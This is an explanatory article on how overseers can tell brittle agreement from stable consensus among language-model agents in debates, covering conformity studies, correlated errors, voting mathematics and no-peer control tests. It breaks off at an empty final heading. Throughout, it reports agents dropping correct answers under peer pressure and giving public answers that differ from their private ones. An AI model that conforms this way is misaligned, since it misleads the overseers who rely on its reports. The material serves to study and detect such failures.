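# How to tell brittle, temporary agreement from stable consensus among language-model agents

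## What it means for language-model agents to agree

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or piece of a word, given the text before it. Developers make a model into an *agent* by giving it its own instructions and context (the text it works from) and letting it exchange messages with other agents. Several agents can then work on one question, such as whether a payment looks fraudulent or whether a patch fixes a bug, and return a single answer. Developers hope that separate attempts will expose each other's mistakes. The *overseer* is the person or program that decides whether to rely on the answer.

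In the plainest sense, agents are in *agreement* when all of them, or a stated share, give the same answer at the same moment. A vote count can show this, but not how the agents reached that answer or whether they would still agree a minute later.

### How a debate runs

The usual procedure is called a *debate*, although the agents have no assigned sides and there is no winner. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe the standard form in *Debate or Vote*. In round 0, every agent answers the question alone. In each later round, every agent receives the question again, along with its peers' answers from the previous round, and answers afresh. All agents update at the same time, though in other designs they take turns. Designs also differ in what the agents share. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a version in which each agent sees its own previous response and a summary of the others' responses,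 including their reasoning.

The agents in such a group may differ very little. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) treats agent *i*'s first answer to a question *x* as a random draw from a distribution *f*(*x*; θ*ᵢ*), where θ*ᵢ* stands for the parameters of the model behind that agent. In the simplest case, every θ*ᵢ* is the same, so the five agents are copies of one model and their first answers differ only because of random sampling.

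After the last round, most systems determine the result by majority vote. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, attribute this to how easy a majority vote is to interpret. A stricter overseer can require unanimity, or a separate language model, the judge, can read the transcript and give a verdict or score. The choice can change the outcome. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents work on a mathematical problem and answer 17, 17 and 13, where 13 is correct. A majority vote returns 17, a unanimity rule returns nothing, and a judge that follows the arithmetic might return 13.

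Opinions are harder to count than numbers because someone must first decide what position each statement takes. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) scored statements about workplace and social norms by keywords such as "concerns" and "makes sense". YS preferred keywords to a judge model because they were cheaper and always gave the same text the same score. Human raters agreed with the keyword scorer 82% of the time on whether a statement went along with the norm, and the scorer underestimated the share of statements that did by about 12 percentage points.

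### Four questions inside one vote count

The three agents in the arithmetic example then read each other's reasoning. One of them corrected its mistake, and the answers became 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped one round earlier would have reported a two-thirds majority for a wrong answer that was about to lose its majority. Duration is one of four things that an overseer might want to know about an agreement:

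- Does it last over further rounds?
- Does it survive changes to the prompt and to the group?
- Do the agents give the same answer in private, that is, in a separate call that the group never sees?
- Is the answer right?

*Transient agreement* is agreement that disappears after more rounds, or once someone removes the prompt or pressure that produced it. *Stable consensus* is agreement that lasts over more rounds, survives specified changes to the prompt and the group, and matches the agents' private answers. Unanimous agreement on an incorrect answer is a *wrong consensus*, which can be as stable as a correct one.

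The word "specified" is needed because no agreement survives every change. For example, a prompt that orders the agents to answer "no" will break up any agreement on "yes". Testers therefore have to state beforehand which changes count, much as formal acceptance rules fix how many agents must agree and for how many rounds. Some cases fit neither definition. If a group repeats its answer for as long as it is observed while its members answer differently in private, the agreement has not dissolved, but it is not a stable consensus either.

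Any one of the four properties can hold while the other three fail. For example, five agents might have to say whether 91 is prime (it is not, because it equals 7 times 13).

- **Only lasting.** The prompt orders the agents to stand by whatever the team announced first. They repeat "prime" for ten rounds, give it up when the order goes, and answer "not prime" in private throughout.
- **Only surviving changes.** Under every wording and with every mix of members, the agents swing to "prime" in round 1 on reading each other's answers. In private they answer "not prime", and in round 2 the group splits again.
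- **Only matching in private.** All five overlook the factor 7 and answer "prime" both in the group and in private. In the next round one of them tries dividing by 7, and the agreement is gone. A prompt that asked for the factors of 91 would have broken it as well.
- **Only right.** The prompt tells everyone to follow Agent 1, which happens to guess "not prime". Private answers are scattered, the guess changes in the next round, and without the instruction there is no agreement at all.

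*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' private decisions with their public ones. Four agents first decided in isolation whether to approve, block or refer each of 480 cases from fields such as hiring and financial compliance. They then read scripted comments that hinted at a group leaning without stating any vote, and decided again in public. With Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 29.2%. In 47.3% of cases, at least three of the four agents were right in private but at most one was right in public, compared with 15.4% of cases for Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash. The private decisions came before the comments, so some agents may have taken the comments as evidence and changed their private answers too. The gap does not by itself show that agents withheld an answer they would still have given in private.

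Agents can be just as sensitive to the prompt, and their answers can depend on details that few overseers would count as part of the question. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had an agent complete a factual statement alone, had three scripted peers assert the same wrong answer, and asked the agent again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the peers' answer on 8% of questions when the transcript showed its own earlier answer, but on 89% when the words "answer submitted" replaced it. The same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's switching rate from 90% to 71%.

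### Four groups that all report 5 to 0

Suppose a company uses four groups of five agents to read customer contracts. The first group reads a gym contract, the second a phone contract, the third an insurance policy and the fourth a software licence. Each group reports that all five agents agree the customer may cancel without paying a fee. The four reports look the same to the overseer, and another round would change none of them.

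The gym group reached agreement through a sound argument. In round 0, three agents answered that the customer owed a cancellation fee. Another agent pointed to a later clause that waives the fee for customers who move house, as this customer had, and the three checked the clause and changed their answers. This agreement does well on all four questions, but it may disappear if the overseer reruns the debate without the agent that found the clause, because that also removes the argument. A fairer test keeps the argument in the debate and varies which agent presents it.

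The phone group was instructed to be cohesive and present one view. Two agents found a fee in round 0 but dropped the point. Further rounds cannot reveal the instruction's effect because every round includes it. Changing the prompt can reveal it. When the overseer deletes the instruction and reruns the debate, the agents split 3 to 2. Private answers may also help if the prompt for them omits the instruction.

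Experiments do not always give such a clean result. YS assigned 16 of 20 agents a private view against a norm and told those agents that they wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of them then spoke neutrally or favourably about the norm in public. When YS removed that goal and the text suggesting that a dissenter would be alone, the range was still 52% to 92%. An overseer who deletes a cohesion instruction and sees no change has ruled out that instruction as the sole cause, but other pressures may remain.

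In the insurance group, the agents speak in turn. The first one answered "no fee" without opening the annex, and the other four repeated it. The overseer can expose the copying by letting a different agent go first, or by having the first speaker say the opposite, and seeing whether the rest follow. The overseer can also expose it by collecting private answers before anyone speaks. Private answers collected afterwards may well match the public ones, because an agent can fully adopt a peer's answer.

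Such a vote provides little evidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the weight of separate votes adds up only if the agents' answers are independent given the correct answer. Suppose each agent alone is right on 70% of such yes-or-no questions, and "fee" and "no fee" are equally likely at the start. Five independent votes for "no fee" then give odds of 0.7⁵ to 0.3⁵, about 69 to 1, or a probability of 98.6%. If four of the agents copied the first, the probability is 70%, the same as with one vote.

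The software group's mistake is the hardest to catch. All five agents are copies of one model, and they count the notice period from the day the customer sends the letter, a common rule in the contracts in the model's training data. Under this contract, the period starts the day the letter arrives, so the customer is late and owes the fee. The agreement survives rewording and reshuffling, and the agents' private answers match, so it is a stable consensus by the definition above even though it is wrong. An agent built on a different model might object, if that model did not pick up the same habit. Otherwise, the only way to find the mistake is to check the answer against a source outside the group, such as a lawyer or the contract's own page of definitions.

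Outside evidence seems to help in practice. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared debates with and without document retrieval on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Retrieval cut the share of debates that ended in a wrong answer from 74.6% to 36.4%.

If the insurance answer also turned out to be wrong, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would classify both the insurance and software groups as cases of *false consensus*. It attributes false consensus to agents updating toward what the others seem to hold, and to agents making correlated errors because they share a base model, training or prompting. The measured rate of premature consensus in real debates depends partly on how debates are labelled, but Pitre and colleagues found it in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful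 ones. Premature consensus is thus a warning sign, though a fair number of debates that show it still end well.

### The human background

Social psychologists studied the difference between what people say in a group and what they think long before anyone could test it on software. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated one real subject with six to eight students he had coached, and asked each person in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of 18 trials, the coached students unanimously named a wrong line. People who judge such lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but the 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of these judgments, although about a quarter of them never did. When one other person in the room answered truthfully, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. The effect has held up fairly well. In *The power of social influence*,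 Franzen and Mader (2023) found an error rate of 33% in Bern, and 25% when they paid for correct answers.

Asch's interviews are as relevant here as his percentages, because subjects who gave the same wrong answer explained it differently. Some had concluded that they were wrong and the others were right, and some did not want to spoil the results. Many suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first responder, but still gave the group's answer.

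Also in 1955, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* separated two kinds of influence that Asch's set-up mixes. *Normative* influence is pressure to meet others' expectations. *Informational* influence is the pull to accept what others report as evidence about reality. Normative influence can lead someone to "say things which one disbelieves". Psychologists now call this *public compliance*, and call a real change of opinion *private acceptance*. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* describes private acceptance as the normal result of informational influence.

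In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, subjects made an average of 7.08 conforming errors face to face and 5.92 when they answered anonymously, sitting behind partitions and pressing buttons. When the most accurate groups could win theatre tickets, anonymous subjects averaged 12.47, even though every conforming error hurt their group's chances. Subjects who first wrote down their own judgment on a signed sheet averaged 1.38.

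Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, applied the distinction to politics. In Kuran's model, a person's private preference is the position he would take in a secret ballot, and *preference falsification* is conveying a different one in public. People weigh the rewards and punishments of a public stand against the discomfort of compromising their integrity. Because the balance shifts as the opposition appears to grow, a regime that many people privately hate can look unshakeable and then lose its support after a minor shock. In September 1977, a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, but the monarchy fell 16 months later.

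For language models, these studies are analogies that suggest what to test but don't explain the results. Asch-style tests on models produce numbers similar to Asch's. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) found that when six scripted peers gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o, by now an old model, went wrong on 24.4% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. But Asch's subjects had reasons such as embarrassment or doubt about their own eyes. A similar percentage is no evidence that a model has those reasons too, especially since Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found that models also change correct answers when a wrong one is repeated without being attributed to a peer.

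In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, however, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple, a choice with no right answer. Four of the six followed their peers more often when the prompt said that votes would have names attached. So the social setting described in a prompt can change a model's answer. The models may have learned from human writing how people vote when others can see, so the votes cannot establish that the models want acceptance.

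The parallels are also imperfect. Seeing its own earlier answer made Qwen3.5-4B more likely to keep it, much as signing a sheet did for Deutsch and Gerard's subjects, but made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to change its answer. "Private" also means less for an agent, because its private answer is a second output from a second prompt rather than an opinion it keeps after the experiment, as a person would. Ni and Zou examined the models' internal representations and found that some agents that had switched to their peers' answer still represented a fact that supported their original one, though the researchers caution that this does not show belief.

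The sudden collapses Kuran describes are mostly missing too. When YS inserted one open dissenter into the discussion, opposition spread widely in at most 26 of 100 scenarios for seven of the eight models. An overseer therefore cannot count on one open dissenter to bring out hidden disagreement among agents.

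## Why a unanimous answer can mislead an overseer

When five agents give the same answer, an overseer will naturally think that they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet formalized this intuition in his jury theorem of 1785. In the theorem, a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each voter is right with the same probability *p*. If *p* is above one half and the voters err independently, the group's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the group less likely to be right.

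The theorem requires voters' mistakes to be independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong. The insurance group's copied votes did not meet this condition.

### How copying weakens a unanimous vote

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. A unanimous answer is then right with probability 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98.5%.

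Now suppose that on half of the questions, two agents copy the third. On those questions the group is always unanimous and is right 80% of the time. Across all questions, the group is unanimous and right with probability 0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.656, and unanimous and wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.104.

| How often two agents copy the third | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
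|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.512 | 0.008 | 98.5% |
| Half the time | 0.656 | 0.104 | 86.3% |
| Always | 0.800 | 0.200 | 80.0% |

Each agent is right 80% of the time in every row, so an overseer who tests the agents one by one will not notice the copying. Copying also makes agreement more common but less informative. The group is unanimous on 52% of questions without copying, 76% with some copying and 100% with full copying.

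Adding agents does not solve the problem. With five agents and copying on half of the questions, a unanimous answer is right 84.9% of the time, slightly less often than with three. Larger groups of independent agents are unanimous less often, so copied answers make up a larger share of the unanimous ones.

Keeping agents apart prevents copying but does nothing about errors that come from shared training, like the software group's.

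### Errors that agents share before they talk

The obvious case of misleading unanimity is agreement among copies of one model. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer each question in a medical exam set eight times. All eight samples agreed on 59% of the questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. An overseer therefore learns little from an 8 to 0 vote without knowing how hard the questions are for that model.

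Mixing models helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared companies. An overseer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get more accurate answers but less independent errors.

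Models can be expected to choose the same wrong option more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and models favour certain letters. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, allowed for letter preferences when comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. Where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option in 50% to 71% of cases, against an expected 27% to 38%. Each of these percentages is based on only 12 to 15 questions. Ding also suspects that a few of the questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. On one, all four models chose D but the answer key listed B. When the key is wrong, correct answers that the models share are counted as shared errors, so some measurements of shared error are probably a little too high.

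Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of votes. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences relate (whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or neither), and Kohli compared their labels on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 is what independence would give and 1 means identical errors. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

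*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of models would count as no more than about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent voters would have been right on 99.99%. People disagree about many of these pairs, so a "wrong" answer sometimes matches the view of a human minority. This disagreement explains little of the shortfall, because the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

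Even measured correlations can underestimate how often a whole group of models fails together, because they describe only pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote among the models could have returned the right answer to those problems, although they may have given different wrong answers rather than agreeing on one.

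Should an overseer at least choose a checker from a different model family? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

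Researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the activations, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the gain is so small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, then with a correlation of 0.36 they both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less correlated one.

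Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. For example, the overseer asks both models, separately, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses consistent errors, such as both models accepting only "larger".

Agreement between separately built models is still good evidence when they have worked alone and the question allows many different wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from four different developers solve problems without seeing each other's work. The models all gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, on 3.0% of graduate-level science questions, and on 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so there are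 many ways to be wrong. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro result to its multiple-choice format, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the science questions have only four options each and many MMLU-Pro questions have ten. The last two figures are shares of all questions, so the error rate among unanimous answers must be higher.

### Why discussion may not raise accuracy

In *Debate or Vote*, most of the benefit of having several agents came from counting their first answers rather than from discussion. The paper compared debates among five copies of a model with a majority vote on the copies' first answers, using seven benchmarks (sets of test questions with known answers). With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, the vote 76.9% and the best of nine debate designs 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

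The paper explains this by modelling debate as a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Each agent can be pictured as having an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. It answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. After reading the group's answers, including its own, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer.

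If three agents each have an urn with four balls for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, each agent is right 80% of the time. On average, 2.4 of their three answers will be right. Adding all three answers to each urn gives it an average of 6.4 right balls out of 8, which is again 80%. In general, if an urn has *A* balls with a share *p* of right ones, and receives *n* answers of which *np* are right on average, its new expected share is (*Ap* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*. A round with three right answers raises the share to 7/8 and a round with none lowers it to 4/8, but the expected change is zero.

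However, the agents become more alike, because they have all added the same balls. In this example, each agent is still right 80% of the time after one round of discussion, but the chance of unanimity rises from 52.0% to 54.3%, and the chance that a unanimous answer is right falls from 98.5% to 97.6%. These changes are larger if agents start with fewer balls, which means they give their own first view less weight relative to what they read.

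The result depends on strong assumptions. Agents must hold, on average, the same belief as the peers whose answers they read, as identical copies do when everyone reads everyone. Every answer must also carry the same weight, so that a correct proof influences an agent no more than a guess does. The paper's case for voting separately requires that the right answer be each agent's most likely one. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, as Qwen3-8B's was on those 100 medical questions, extra votes only make the mistake look more certain.

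In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. But real debates can also do worse than it predicts. On arithmetic, the Qwen group's vote was right on 67% of problems after three rounds of debate, compared with 81% for a single agent and 99% for a vote without debate.

### When discussion does help

Discussion can raise accuracy if something makes right answers more persuasive than wrong ones. *Debate or Vote* estimated how much accuracy could rise by fixing the answer of any agent that got it right, which lifted average accuracy to about 83%. This needs an answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. Two usable variants nudged agents towards the previous round's majority and raised the average from about 73% to 76%, but a plain vote reached the same accuracy.

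*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the martingale as a special case and works out when debate beats a vote. Debate raises accuracy when it rescues a right answer that was outvoted or finds one that nobody had proposed, and lowers accuracy when it overturns a right answer that had won. Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, and a minority holds the right answer on another 20%. A debate that rescues 30% of those minority answers gains 6 percentage points. If it also overturns 10% of the answers the vote got right, it loses 7 points and leaves the group worse off. Because the vote is usually right, even a low rate of overturned answers can outweigh the gains.

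Whether debate helps depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues found no gain from debate with Qwen2.5-3B. With the newer Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% accuracy on eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote. Most of that gain came from one set of 60 questions on moral topics, where debate scored 50% and a vote scored 30%. The average gain on the other seven sets was 0.8 points.

Other work deliberately changes the assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* starts with more varied first answers, so that a correct one is more likely to be among them, and trains agents to state their confidence and weigh that of their peers. This method beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to criticise what they read, so that their own checking moves them towards the right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via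 Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote. Hu's proof assumes, among other things, that the group's first answers include a correct one. The two proofs do not conflict, because they start from different assumptions.

An overseer can also learn from the arguments that lost. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that a judge who sees only the points on which agents agree can never do better, on average, than an ideal judge who sees everything they said. The first judge does worse whenever the disagreements contain evidence about the answer that the agreed points lack. A report that gives only the final 5 to 0 vote leaves out any such evidence.

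### Ten copies of one model

Agents in a debate get several attempts at a question, so it is unfair to compare them with an agent that answers once. A better comparison is a *no-peer control*, a matched run in which each agent reconsiders its answer without seeing anyone else's. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran this comparison with teams of ten copies of one model over three rounds. They tested three small open models on school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers and on hard academic questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting.

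In the debate, each agent read its nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the control, which the paper calls isolated self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer. Both conditions ended with a vote. The agreement columns below show the average share of the ten agents that chose the most common answer.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, alone | Agreement, debate | Agreement, alone |
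|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, academic | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

Debate was less accurate in all six comparisons, although both of Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate also produced considerably more agreement for Qwen and Llama. An overseer who judged the two methods by how strongly the agents agreed would have preferred debate in four of the six comparisons, without gaining accuracy.

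The control also makes debate look less effective. Qwen agents that debated the mathematics problems got 58.8% right, compared with 25.6% for a single agent that answered once, but agents that reconsidered alone and then voted did at least as well as those that debated. In a third condition, where agents read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, Qwen scored 63.2% on mathematics, significantly more than in the debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic methods, but reading peers' reasoning about the same problem still gave no measurable advantage.

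Qwen's behaviour on the academic questions looks much like a martingale. After reading their peers' responses, its agents abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. If about 60 of every 100 answers were right beforehand, the agents lost 7.7 right answers and gained 7.6, so accuracy barely changed. On mathematics, Ministral's agents abandoned 70.0% of their right answers and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones, which made them less accurate.

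Debate also used between 2 and 3.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as reconsidering alone, mostly because every agent had to read what nine others wrote.

These results apply to small models without assigned roles, and five of the six rows are based on only 100 questions. The set-up may also have put debate at a disadvantage. Agents saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which can cut off an argument before its decisive step. They also saw the most confident peers first, although the models' stated confidence poorly predicted which of them were right.

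## Finding out what made the agents change their answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna used the no-peer control to compare whole teams. An overseer can also run it on one agent at a time to find out why that agent changed its answer. In the gym group, three agents switched from "fee" to "no fee" after a peer pointed to a later clause in the contract. The transcript shows that the switches followed the argument, but not whether the argument caused them. The agents might have noticed the clause on a second reading without the peer's help, or they might have switched because a peer disagreed, whatever its argument.

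### Three runs from one starting point

To tell these explanations apart, the overseer saves each agent's round-0 answer and replays the next round three times from that point:

1. In the no-peer control, the agent sees the question and its own answer, and answers again.
2. In the answers-only run, it also sees its peers' round-0 answers.
3. In the full run, it sees its peers' answers and their reasoning.

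The rest of the prompt has to stay the same, including whether the agent sees its own earlier answer, which made a large difference in Ni and Zou's experiment. Each run is a separate call, so nothing carries over between runs.

If a gym agent switches to "no fee" in the no-peer control, the switch counts as *instability*, because it happened without peers. If the agent keeps "fee" in the control but switches when it sees its peers' bare answers, the switch is *strict conformity*. If it keeps "fee" in both runs and switches only when it can read about the clause, it has adopted the answer after reading reasons.

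### How much of the change came from peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five copies of GPT-4o in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. The agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on 1,048 of them in round 0. Complete records exist for 1,040 of those 1,048 questions, which gives 5,200 agent-question pairs.

In 1,923 pairs (37.0%), the agent changed its answer in the no-peer control. That left 3,277 stable pairs. In 960 of these (29.3%), the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing only its peers' answers. In another 487, it switched only after reading their reasoning.

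| When the agent changed its answer | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no peers (instability) | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| On seeing peers' answers (strict conformity) | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only on reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Of the remaining pairs, 1,687 kept the same answer in all three runs and 143 fitted none of these patterns.

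Without the control, the agents would have looked far more conformist. They changed their answers in 2,436 of the answers-only runs (46.9% of all pairs), but in 1,342 of those cases the same agent also changed its answer in the control, where it had no peers to follow.

In the table, agents that changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasoning made slightly more new errors than corrections, whereas agents that reconsidered alone made many more corrections than errors. About a third of the changes in each row replaced one wrong answer with another, which can bring a group closer to agreement without making any agent right.

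Group accuracy was the same whether the agents read each other's reasoning or reconsidered alone. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote on the first answers was right 76.22% of the time. The vote was right 77.35% of the time both after the agents reconsidered alone and after the full run, in which they read each other's reasoning, but the full run used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong.

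Individual agents did improve on the disputed questions, from 42.2% right after reconsidering alone to 45.9% after the full run. But a correction helps the group only if it changes the outcome of the vote. If three agents are already right and a fourth switches to their answer, average accuracy rises but the group's answer stays the same.

These rates are for one model, on questions hard enough to cause disagreement. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer in 11.9% of the controls that showed it no peer answers, and Qwen3-Plus did so in 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed its answer less often (47.8%) when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them may have made its answers more stable. An overseer therefore has to measure instability in the model being used rather than rely on another model's rate.

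A single control run is also a noisy measure. When Hao and colleagues put the same graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o three times in identical, isolated calls, two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. An agent can therefore keep its answer in the control by chance, then switch to a peer's answer in the next run for reasons unrelated to its peers, and the definition counts that as strict conformity. The definition also misses some real conformity, because it excludes every agent that changed its answer in the control, including some that peers would have moved anyway. The overseer can roughly estimate the first error by running the control twice and counting how often an agent that kept its answer in the first control switches to a peer's answer in the second, where it cannot see its peers' answers.

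### What earlier experiments could not separate

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* makes some older results harder to interpret. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* had groups of three agents debate for two rounds, using various mixtures of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. On a set of common-sense questions, all ten groups scored lower after debating than they would have by voting on their first answers. On MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, two Llama agents and one Mistral agent fell from 51.8% to 43.6%, and one Llama agent with two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents and one weaker agent lost about 2 points, which could be chance. But a group with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

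In most of these groups, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. This suggests that disagreement moved them, but they may also have been unsure of those answers and might have changed them alone. The experiment compared debate with a vote on the first answers, so it doesn't show how many of the right-to-wrong changes would have happened without peers.

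BenchForm, which Weng and colleagues published in 2025, has a similar gap. It contains 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and tests an agent in five settings. In three of them, the agent answers alone, after six scripted peers give the right answer, or after they give a wrong one. In the other two, the peers first build up a record over several earlier questions. Under "Trust" they answer those correctly and then give a wrong answer to the final question, and under "Doubt" they do the reverse. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly alone but wrongly in each of the other settings.

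| Model | Peers wrong | Trust: peers right before, wrong now | Doubt: peers wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all of these numbers conformity rates, but the Doubt column is better described as distrust. There, the peers answered the final question correctly, and the agent, which had been right alone, got it wrong. The other two columns count any change from right to wrong, even to an answer that no peer gave. Because the agent answered alone only once, we can't tell how often it would have changed its answer on a second try without peers. The benchmark still shows that a group's history matters. Llama3-70B was three times as likely to go wrong with peers that had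 earned its trust as with peers it had just met.

Asking an agent why it gave an answer is no substitute for running it again without its peers. Weng and colleagues classed 514 answers as conforming and asked the agents to explain them. Llama3-70B's replies acknowledged the other agents' influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B's did so in only 7 of 260.

### Changing the request

Simply asking an agent for a second answer can change the result. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its own earlier answers to science questions, with no peers involved. It changed 8.8% of them when told to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when told to "reconsider". The debate prompt in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* called for "an updated answer", which is close to a request for a change.

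A sensible first variation is therefore a neutral request that doesn't tell the agents to agree. The overseer should repeat all three runs with this wording. If the number of changed answers falls equally with and without peers, the new wording has reduced instability but hasn't changed the influence of peers.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested telling agents to care only about being right, using a prompt that promised a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise it. The prompt did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases these changes became more common.

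### Changing the pressure

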